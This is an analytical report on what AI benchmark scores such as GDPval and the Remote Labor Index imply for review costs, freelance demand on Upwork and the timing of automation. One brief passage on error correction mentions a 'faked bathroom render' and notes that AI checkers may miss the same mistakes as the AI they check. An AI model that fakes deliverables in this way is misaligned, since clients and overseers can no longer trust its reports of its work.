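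The two rows roughly describe the same AI model held to different standards. GPT-5 scored 39 per cent against the experts, but by the earlier estimate, about 82 per cent of its deliverables were usable. An employer who insists on expert quality would save about an eighth of the time, while one who accepts anything usable would save more than half. Each task would then take 190 minutes, so five people could do the work of ten, and the firm might cut half the team unless it found more work for them.

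#### The published savings

Patwardhan and colleagues use the stricter standard and calculate costs from median wages, at $361 for doing a task and $86 for reviewing it. In the table, a figure above 1 means an expert working with the AI is faster or cheaper than one working alone.

| Model | *w* | Speed, one try | Cost, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
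| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.46× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.28× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.39× | 1.63× |

If experts had to check the model's work, GPT-4o would have slowed them down, while GPT-5 would have saved them some time and money. Those savings are far smaller than the ones calculated without checking, which put GPT-5 at 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than an expert.

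The columns for repeated tries assume that the expert keeps asking until the AI produces something usable, and that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates how much the AI helps, because a person would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing. But it may overstate it, because a model fails some tasks every time. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 completed 23 per cent of tasks per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have produced at least one success on 88 per cent of the tasks, but the actual figure was 40 per cent.

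Average times and average win rates are enough to reproduce the published savings figures. Using averages probably makes the savings look too large, because models do better on short tasks, where a success saves less time. If an AI completes a two-hour task and fails a ten-hour one, its success rate is 50 per cent, but a person still has to do ten of the twelve hours of work.

Other assumptions make the savings look too small. A person who finds a wrong total in a spreadsheet can usually correct it instead of starting again. The review time comes from graders seeing a task for the first time, and someone who knew the client could probably check the work faster. The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor would often spend reviewing work done by a person.

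The biggest omission may be the cost of serious mistakes. About 1.8 per cent of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If a reviewer missed one in ten of those, 0.18 per cent would get through. At *w* = 0.4, using the AI saves about $58 per task, so the saving disappears if such a mistake costs more than about $32,000 on average. That seems possible in medicine or law, although a fair comparison would subtract the cost of people's own catastrophic mistakes.

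### Ten steps in a row

The tasks in a job also depend on each other. One person's forecast, for example, goes into another's budget. If a project has ten steps and an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). With 100 steps, the chance is about 0.6 per cent. To get all ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, the agent would need to get each one right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

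The steps are rarely independent. Suppose half of an agent's projects are familiar, and it never makes a mistake on them, while the other half are unfamiliar, and it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It still gets 95 per cent of steps right on average, but it completes about 67 per cent of the projects, because its mistakes are concentrated in the unfamiliar ones.

The true figure can also be lower than 60 per cent. A test of a single step usually starts from correct files, but in a long project the agent works from its own earlier output and has to keep track of more and more material. Its success rate on the tenth step may be below 95 per cent even if the first nine went well. An early mistake can also cause errors in later steps, as the wrong count did in the cheque-processing task.

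Error correction can make up for a lot of unreliability. Suppose an agent is doing a ten-step task and gets each attempt at a step right 95 per cent of the time. If it catches four fifths of its mistakes and retries those steps once, each step succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time, and all ten succeed 89 per cent of the time. If it catches only a fifth of its mistakes, all ten succeed 66 per cent of the time.

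So the kind of mistakes an agent makes matters a great deal. A program crash is obvious, but a wrong guess about what the client wants may go unnoticed until the client sees the result. AI checkers may also miss the same mistakes as the AI they check, as the faked bathroom render suggests.

Still, even a basic check can help. Patwardhan and colleagues used a prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points and increased the share of runs in which the model looked at its own work from 15 to 97 per cent.

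### Why the last tasks can be worth the most

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, a product needs many steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole thing. The theory is named after the rubber seal that failed before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI, and *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) explains their model step by step.

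A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is the worker's productivity, *a*, times the hours spent on it. The qualities multiply, so the worker's output is (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. If the firm automates *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker can spend all the time on the others:

output = *θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose a worker with a productivity of 1 spends one hour on each of ten tasks. Each task has a quality of 1, and output, which is the product of the ten qualities, is also 1. If AI takes over five tasks at a quality of 0.7, the worker can spend two hours on each of the other five, which raises their quality to 2. Output rises to 0.7⁵ × 2⁵, or about 5.4, even though the AI is worse than the worker at the tasks it took over. Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus", and it can raise the worker's pay.

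The size of the gain depends on quality rising in proportion to time. A lawyer with twice as long for a client meeting may not handle it twice as well. If the extra time did not improve quality at all, output in the example would fall to 0.7⁵, or 0.17. Most jobs are probably between these two cases, so whether partial automation helps a worker depends on how much extra time improves the remaining tasks.

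If the qualities do multiply, adding up the tasks that AI can do is a poor way to predict job losses. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that, for this reason, standard measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate displacement.

#### Slow progress and sudden replacement

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when AI improves smoothly. Imas gives the example of a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one of a worker's tasks. The firm still needs the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but it saves the whole salary if this is the last one. So firms have a stronger reason to automate jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, than jobs with many, such as management consulting.

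A reader commenting on Imas's article concludes that workers "will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". If that's right, rising pay would not be a sign that a job is safe. An occupation could look healthy for years while AI took over most of its tasks, then shrink quickly once AI could do the last ones.

#### How much more work customers want

People who do a valuable task can still lose their jobs if there isn't enough of that work for all of them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy and on understanding clients. But if each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, clients have to bring ten times as many to keep every lawyer busy.

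Whether employment rises or falls when workers become more productive depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If workers become *g* times as productive, and if the price falls in the same proportion and elasticity is constant, employment is multiplied by *g*^(*ε* − 1). With a tenfold rise in productivity, an elasticity of 0.5 leaves about a third of the jobs, while an elasticity of 1.5 roughly triples them.

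Pay also depends on how many people can do the remaining work. In a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Assessing the real impact of automation on jobs*, the economist David Autor compares taxi drivers with proofreaders. Technology made it easier to become a driver, so employment rose by 249 per cent between 2000 and 2020 while wages stagnated. Software took over proofreaders' simple spell-checking and left them the work that requires more expertise, so their wages rose but the number of jobs fell.

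### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They treat every task as a weak link, so the scarcest tasks limit output however abundant the others become. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential.

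Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Then:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Jones and Tonetti use all cognitive work as an example and assume it accounts for a third of GDP. The last column shows the same formula for work like that in GDPval. It uses the high end of the earlier estimate, 14 per cent of wages, which is about 9 per cent of GDP if two thirds of GDP goes to labour.

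| *σ* | Gain from all cognitive work | Gain from work like GDPval's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 34% |

At *σ* = 1, the gain would be infinite in both cases. So the result depends heavily on *σ*, which tests of AI don't measure. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that a computer can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

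The people who do the remaining tasks could gain a lot. Infinitely abundant cognitive work would cost nothing, so all income would go to the other tasks. Income from those tasks would rise from two thirds of GDP to all of a GDP that is 19 per cent larger, an increase of about 78 per cent. However, part of that increase would go to owners of capital. The calculation also assumes that the amount of other work stays fixed. In reality, many displaced office workers would look for jobs in care or construction, which would raise output further but hold down pay in those jobs.

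The long-run effect depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5 per cent of tasks stayed human and AI did the rest infinitely well, output would rise 3.6-fold at *σ* = 0.3, or 20-fold at *σ* = 0.5. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the human tasks.

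In their preliminary simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once AI has taken over the last weak links.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to how much weak links limit output. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, argues that the 13 per cent growth by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario is too low, and expects at least 30 per cent because automation will, in this view, come sooner. Someone can accept the formula and still hold that view if they expect AI and robots to leave few tasks for people. The test scores provide little evidence on whether that will happen, because the test makers mostly left out physical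 care, negotiation and other likely weak links.

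## Do rising scores show up in paid work?

If AI can do more freelance work, clients should eventually buy less of it from people. Upwork is the best place to check this, because SWE-Lancer's jobs and most of the Remote Labor Index's projects came from there. Clients on Upwork have cut back on several kinds of work that AI does well, but the decline began years before AI could complete many of the index's projects. The most detailed data end between March and June 2026, so they can't show whether the jump in the index's scores since then has had any effect.

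### Which services clients still ask for

Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared how people use ChatGPT with what clients ask freelancers to do. They had an AI model sort 36,896 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's categories of work. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the conversations but only 1.3 per cent of Upwork's job postings in early 2026. Video and animation made up 1.0 per cent of the conversations and 10.0 per cent of the postings.

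They then checked whether freelancers had lost work in the categories where people use ChatGPT most. They divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of postings in early 2023. If ChatGPT were simply replacing freelancers, categories with a high ratio would lose share of postings and those with a low ratio would gain it. This happened in 43 of 63 categories, but about half of the 63 would have fitted the pattern by chance. Of the rest, 14 lost share despite a low ratio and six gained share despite a high one.

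Unusual figures for early 2023 probably did not produce this pattern. A category that was unusually busy then would have both a low ratio and a falling share, which would hide substitution. But the sample covers only individual consumer accounts, so it probably misses a lot of the work people do with coding agents. Web development, for example, made up only 0.5 per cent of the conversations but lost 1.98 percentage points of share between early 2025 and early 2026, more than any other category.

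A category can also gain share while its postings fall. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article that collects platform statistics, cites the data firm Vollna's count that Upwork's total postings fell by 19.1 per cent in the first half of 2026. If that figure is right, postings for video and animation fell by about 6 per cent, though their share rose from 8.6 to 10.0 per cent. Postings for mobile development, the biggest gainer, would still have grown by about 14 per cent.

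#### Bigger budgets and more hours

Chin and colleagues also compared AI-related postings, such as requests to build a chatbot into an app or improve AI-generated text, with other postings in the same category and month. Fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher for the AI-related postings. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days.

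This doesn't show that AI makes a given project bigger, because connecting a chatbot to an online shop is already a larger job than fixing a broken page. The comparison also leaves out clients who do a job with ChatGPT instead of posting it.

All six researchers work at OpenAI or Upwork. OpenAI benefits if people believe its products create work, and Upwork benefits if investors believe clients will keep hiring freelancers. The study emphasises shares and budgets, which look better for both companies than the total number of postings. But it also reports that content-writing postings fell at more than twice the overall rate between early 2023 and early 2025, a finding neither company had much reason to publicise.

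### Fewer contracts and cheaper freelancers

Siddiq and Zhang, who have no such ties, measured contracts rather than postings in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026). They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022, and counted their 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They gave each freelancer's category an exposure score, the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time or less. Then they checked whether contracts fell more in categories with higher exposure scores after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

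This method attributes to AI only the part of the fall in contracts that exceeds the fall in unexposed work. If contracts fell by 20 per cent in translation and 14 per cent in an unexposed category, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of about 7 per cent (1 − 0.80/0.86). Siddiq and Zhang found roughly this effect for translation, the most exposed category. In the last four quarters, the effect was 9.6 per cent. For a freelancer with average exposure, the overall estimate implies a fall of about 2.3 per cent.

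These figures may be too low because AI probably affected the comparison group too. Audio production, logo design and graphic design all have an exposure score of 0.0, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*. The scores measure what a language model can do with text, but other AI tools generate pictures and sound. An earlier study, summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent because of generative AI, and that postings for automatable writing and coding fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual jobs. If AI also took work from designers and musicians, comparing translators with them understates the damage to translators.

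The effect already averaged about 6 per cent over the first ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, through March 2025. This figure is calculated from the average for all 14 quarters and the larger figure for the last four. When the Remote Labor Index came out half a year later, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of its projects. A forecaster who relied on that score would have expected almost no effect on the market, though AI may already have been fully automating simpler jobs that the index leaves out, such as content writing.

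#### Price matters more

Siddiq and Zhang also looked at whom clients hired. They predicted each freelancer's contracts from the profile's self-description, education and experience, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate, and measured how much each of these four parts contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed category, the contribution of the first three parts fell by 7.8 per cent in total, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 per cent.

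The evidence suggests that price matters more because clients want to pay less, rather than because they see a high rate as a sign of quality. In the last four quarters, the gap in contracts between the more expensive half of freelancers and the cheaper half narrowed by 7.9 per cent more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Siddiq and Zhang think clients see less reason to pay for experience because they expect AI to even out the quality of the work.

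The profiles and rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so the researchers don't know exactly what clients saw when they hired someone in 2023. The snapshot also leaves out people who had deleted their accounts. If those freelancers had lost the most work, demand fell more than the researchers measured.

### Upwork's small contracts

Upwork (2026) reported that clients spent $966.4 million through the platform in the second quarter of 2026, 4 per cent less than a year earlier. Spending on AI-related work rose more than 22 per cent, and average annual spending per client rose 5 per cent. Chief executive Hayden Brown said that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation". Huxiu reported that the company had told investors earlier in the year that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Upwork had identified about 10 per cent of its volume as more exposed to automation,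 and PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that simple jobs were disappearing faster than Upwork had expected.

More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are small contracts by price, with a median of $200. But the median project took 11.5 hours, so many of these cheap projects were not simple. A freelancer in a low-wage country may charge $200 for several days of animation, while an American might charge the same for an afternoon of editing. AI could therefore take many of the contracts under $500 and still fail most of the projects in the index.

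Upwork's weak results may not be due to AI alone. According to Asianet Newsable's *UPWK Stock Headed For Worst Single-Day Fall In 3 Months*, Brown also blamed changes to Google's search engine that reduced the number of new clients coming to Upwork. Upwork forecast that third-quarter revenue would be 4 to 8 per cent lower than in the second quarter, but the forecast doesn't separate the effects of the two causes.

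### Does demand fall where AI passes the index?

The table compares early results on the Remote Labor Index with changes in Upwork's postings. The 2025 shares and the relative changes are calculated from Chin and colleagues' published figures.

| Kind of work | AI on the index | Share of postings, early 2025 | Share, early 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Some early successes | 0.66% | 0.37% | −44% |
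| Content writing | Left out because AI could do much of it | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Graphic design | Some early successes | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | Mostly failures | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Video and animation | Mostly failures | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

The directions match in all five rows, but the sizes do not. Agents' first successes included logos and advertisements, yet graphic design barely lost any share. One reason could be that an Upwork category is much broader than the tasks AI passes. Graphic design, for example, includes both single advertisements and 200-page catalogues.

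Rising scores match changes in paid work less closely for software. AI improved rapidly in 2025 on SWE-Lancer's web and mobile jobs, which would suggest less demand for both kinds of developer. Web development did lose the most share of any category, but mobile development gained the most.

### How freelancers lose work that AI can't finish

Clients can spend less on freelancers even when AI can't complete a project alone or match a professional's work.

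Clients can do part of the job themselves with AI. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of freelancers in Bangladesh, one participant said that clients often build "60 to 70%" of a software project with AI and then get stuck. That unfinished software would fail on the index, just as an empty file would, even though it has replaced more than half of the work a freelancer might have been paid for and created a smaller job for someone who can finish it. Brown said that clients were looking for people to complete or fix projects they had started with AI. Huxiu reports that postings for such repairs rose by 70 per cent in a year.

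Clients can also accept lower quality. A shop owner may prefer a free logo to a slightly better $200 one, but the index counts the free one as a failure. The threat of using AI can also lower prices. Clients on marketplaces like Upwork can compare many sellers, and one of the Bangladeshi freelancers said clients might offer less for a design because AI could do it. Another said his community's unwritten minimum of five dollars for a logo had collapsed, though he blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then design templates and AI. Only three participants described price pressure directly, so the interviews show how it happens but not how often.

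Clients can also hire a freelancer who uses AI. Many freelancers now use it, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026). Huxiu describes a marketing specialist, Marcus Grimm, who used AI to cut his work for each client from ten hours a week to five, and went from about four clients to eight. He still works about 40 hours a week, but now does work that would previously have taken two people. AI has not completed any of those projects unaided. Upwork promoted his case, so it may be unusually successful.

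Clients may also still hire a person for a job that AI can do, either because they don't know AI can do it or because they want someone to be responsible for the result.

### More code, but few more releases

Software developers adopted AI early, so their work shows what happens when people use it heavily. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compared how each one's output changed. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

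The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

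Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. For example, if a new version takes four hours of coding and six hours of other work, making the coding 2.8 times as fast with AI cuts the total from 10 hours to about 7.4. The developer can then release only about 35 per cent more versions. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be 67 per cent.

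The gain could grow as AI takes over the later stages. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, while all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30 per cent. Most of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks end with a working fix, so a higher score is weak evidence of how quickly a company could review and release more software.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could also be valuable.

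### What a forecaster would have got right

Someone who knew only the test scores could have predicted that freelancers would lose more writing and data work than animation or 3D work. They could also have guessed that large projects would hold up better than small ones, because models do worse on longer tasks. Huxiu reports that on Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, the number of active buyers fell 21.9 per cent in the year to mid-2026, while the number of clients who completed projects worth more than $1,000 rose 13 per cent.

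The same person would have been badly wrong about timing. Exposed freelancers had already been losing contracts for more than two years when the index's scores for unaided work were still close to zero. The person also couldn't have predicted from the scores that clients would favour cheaper freelancers or pay people to repair AI's work. In software, they would have expected a large rise in finished products, because the scores don't measure the work between a correct fix and a product that people use.

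The index's rise to 41.3 per cent allows a better test. If the newest models can do much of the animation and CAD work that earlier ones failed, postings for that work should start to fall relative to other Upwork postings. If they don't, either the new successes are mostly in other kinds of work or clients are slow to change how they buy these services.

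## What do the scores imply about when automation arrives?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 per cent of projects completed in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent a little over a year later. The first score was a fair measure of AI in 2025 but a poor guide to how soon AI would improve, though many readers had taken it as a sign that automation was far away.

### What people concluded from 2.5 per cent

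*Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, suggested citing the result to anyone who claims that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. Jason Hausenloy, one of the index's researchers, said that current models were "not close" to automating real jobs, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026). Mazeika and colleagues described performance as near the floor but found that newer models were steadily improving.

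Hausenloy was talking about the models of the time, and he was right. The five-year claim is about how fast models improve, which a single score can't measure. That claim is still unresolved, but a score of 2.5 per cent was never strong evidence against it.

An AI can score near zero even if it can do much of the work. If every project had ten independent parts and a mistake in any one of them failed the whole project, an AI would have needed the following success rates on each part to get the best scores on the index.

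| Date | Best score | Parts done correctly | Parts done wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 69% | 31% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 83% | 17% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 92% | 8% |

Under these assumptions, the AI was doing more than two thirds of the work correctly while it was still failing nearly every project. Its error rate then roughly halved twice, first in eight months and then in about four. Real projects don't fit these assumptions exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

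By the same arithmetic, scores would rise more slowly near the top. To complete 90 per cent of the projects, the AI could get only about 1 per cent of the parts wrong. Its error rate would have to halve three more times, which would take one to two years at the pace so far.

Predictions about automation based on current abilities have been wrong before. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. Generative AI learns from data, so programmers didn't have to plan for everything. The article contrasts this with Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. He didn't rely on what AI could do at the time, but he had to assume that enough computing power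 would produce human-level ability.

### Extrapolating from two scores

The Center for AI Safety announced in July 2026 that the best score had more than quadrupled in under eight months, and Clark repeated the claim in his newsletter. Ratios like this are misleading when the starting score is near zero. Fable 5's 15.8 per cent was 6.3 times the launch score. Another rise by the same factor would have taken the best score to almost 100 per cent by March 2027, and a third rise that large would have been impossible.

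A straight line is the simplest alternative. The score rose by 13.3 percentage points in about eight months, or 1.66 points a month. If *m* is the number of months after early July 2026, then:

score = 15.8 + 1.66*m*

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly near zero, fastest at 50 per cent, and slowly again near 100. On this curve, the odds of success (projects completed for each project failed) grow by the same factor every month. They were 1 to 39 at launch and about 1 to 5.3 in July, so they grew 7.3-fold in eight months, or by about 28 per cent a month. If *p* is the share of projects completed, then:

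*p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.188 × 1.28^*m*

| | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 10 November 2026 | 23% | 35% |
| Score in December 2026 | about 24% | about 40% |
| Date of 50% | March 2028 | January 2027 |
| Date of 90% | March 2030 | October 2027 |

The two curves fit the data equally well, because either type of curve can be drawn through any two points. But they give dates 14 months apart for when AI will complete half of the projects, and more than two years apart for when it will complete 90 per cent.

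Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on 10 November, higher than either curve predicted even for December. Its 95 per cent interval, from 35.2 to 47.6 per cent, excludes the straight line's prediction and only just includes the logistic curve's. Without Fable 5.2, the straight line would have looked like the better forecast, because the next best model on the same leaderboard, Opus 5.5, scored 21.3 per cent, slightly below that line.

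A straight line drawn from the launch score to Fable 5.2's reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 90 per cent in February 2028. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches those levels in December 2026 and August 2027. One new result has moved the straight-line date for 90 per cent forward by about two years.

#### How uncertain the dates are

The July forecast would have been very uncertain even if everyone had agreed on the shape of the curve. The table repeats it with different starting figures. The slow case uses the top of the 95 per cent interval for the launch score (5.3 per cent) and the bottom of the interval for July (11.8 per cent). The fast case uses the bottom of the launch interval (1.2 per cent) and the top of the July interval (21.0 per cent). To allow for the change of setup, the last row assumes that with July's software and time limits the best launch agent would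 have completed 15 projects instead of six.

| Starting figures | 50%, line | 50%, logistic | 90%, line | 90%, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | March 2028 | January 2027 | March 2030 | October 2027 |
| Slow case | June 2030 | January 2028 | July 2034 | September 2029 |
| Fast case | June 2027 | October 2026 | October 2028 | April 2027 |
| Better setup at launch | November 2028 | July 2027 | September 2031 | December 2028 |

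The slow and fast cases are extreme because each requires large errors in opposite directions in the two scores. All the agents attempted the same projects, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Still, in July a careful forecaster could have ruled out few dates between late 2026 and 2030 for reaching the 50 per cent mark.

Both curves also assume that AI can eventually score 100 per cent, which may be wrong. A second professional given the same brief might not match the first on every project, and evaluators make mistakes. If these problems cap the score at 85 per cent, AI will never reach 90 per cent, however good it gets.

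New models also do not always improve on older ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval, so judges would be expected to prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44 per cent of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so its rating may be lower because it did less work.

All of these dates are for results on the test, not for changes in the economy. An AI that completes half of the index's projects can't necessarily do half of all remote work, and clients might take years to change what they buy.

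### Why project length doesn't help

Forecasters of AI's progress in software often extrapolate task length instead of a score. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times people on a range of tasks and estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The time horizon can keep growing when scores on any one set of tasks are stuck near zero or 100 per cent, as long as testers can find tasks of a suitable length.

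The method can be written as a formula. If a task takes a person time *t*, and the model's horizon is *h*, then its chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model completes 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The method works only if *b* is clearly above zero.

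The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index and found that it doesn't work. When the Center grouped the projects by how long they took a person, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

Suppose, for example, that a model completes 15 per cent of five-hour projects and 17 per cent of 50-hour projects. The formula fits these figures, but it gives the model a meaningless horizon of about two trillion hours and predicts that the model will succeed on most projects longer than that.

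The time a project takes a person is a poor measure of how difficult it is for AI, because people and AI are slow at different things. The Center points out that current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Brand and Burnham looked at the public projects and thought the long ones mostly involved fiddly details. One arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30 hours, and the earbud model and animations took 60. Some of those hours went on manual work that software can do quickly, while other parts need a good ear or eye.

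Longer coding tasks usually involve more decisions and more chances to make a mistake, and the Center accepts that they are harder for AI. But coding tasks are also more alike than those in a set that mixes logos, floor plans and songs, where the kind of work probably affects difficulty more than length does.

The data are too limited to rule out a gentle decline. If the projects were split into four groups of 60, Fable 5's success rate in each group would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Freelancers also rounded their hours, and a slow freelancer may take 20 hours on work that another would finish in ten, which would obscure any pattern. But a decline as steep as the one in the two-hour example would probably have been visible. The Center thinks the pattern may change as models improve.

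This finding suggests that coding forecasts may not apply to other work. An AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks may still fail at an animation project of the same length. The finding also weakens the idea that models scored lower on the index than on GDPval because the index's projects were longer.

#### What experts expect in coding

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on METR's stricter measure, the length of software task that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, and the public expected that by 2037.

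The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts either expected progress to slow a lot after 2026 or didn't compare their answers.

It is also unusual for superforecasters to give the earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that superforecasters and experts usually agree, and that when they differ, the experts tend to predict more progress.

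### Forecasts that use the tests

A few forecasts are about the Remote Labor Index itself. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, ran a market called *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* on the best score at the end of 2026. In February 2026, when the best score was about 4 per cent, its traders' median forecast was about 30 per cent, and they gave about a one-in-three chance of 40 per cent or more.

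Extrapolating from the scores available in February would have been much less accurate than the traders' forecast. A straight line from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent gives about 8 per cent for 10 November, and a logistic curve gives about 14. The traders expected progress to speed up, but they still guessed too low. Only 20 people had traded, so their advantage over the extrapolations could have been luck. The market's rules exclude AI runs that cost more than paying people for the same work, so the official score may not decide who wins.

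Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* had even fewer traders, with seven. In March 2026, they gave 2027 a 65 per cent chance and 2028 a 19 per cent chance. Their forecast looked bold at the time because the best score was about 4 per cent. With Fable 5.2 included, the logistic curve reaches 80 per cent in May 2027 and the straight line in November 2027.

The February market used a question from a survey that AI Digest ran with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts in the previous year's survey were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The same forecasters' median date for AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project says the forecasters'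 accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest the world is on track for that date.

People who expected such AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later, so accurate predictions of next year's scores don't seem to show who is right about when it will arrive.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks complex benchmarks are a flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs, and uses GDPval as his example. In February 2026, he tried AI on three of his own work tasks, and it failed them. He predicted that the result would be different by the end of the decade, according to Hong and colleagues. Even an AI that could do all three tasks would not necessarily be able to replace him.

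#### Forecasts about jobs

Forecasts about employment are much more cautious. The median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are that total US employment will rise by 1 per cent by 2027, then fall 0.5 per cent by 2030 and 4 per cent by 2035. One forecaster there expects AI's limits and slow adoption to delay the effects, but thinks firms that use AI heavily could force competitors to adapt faster.

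The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found a similar contrast among economists. On average, they gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Yet the economists' forecasts for the main economic indicators mostly stayed close to existing trends. They may be underestimating such AI's effect on the economy, or they may expect firms to adopt it slowly.

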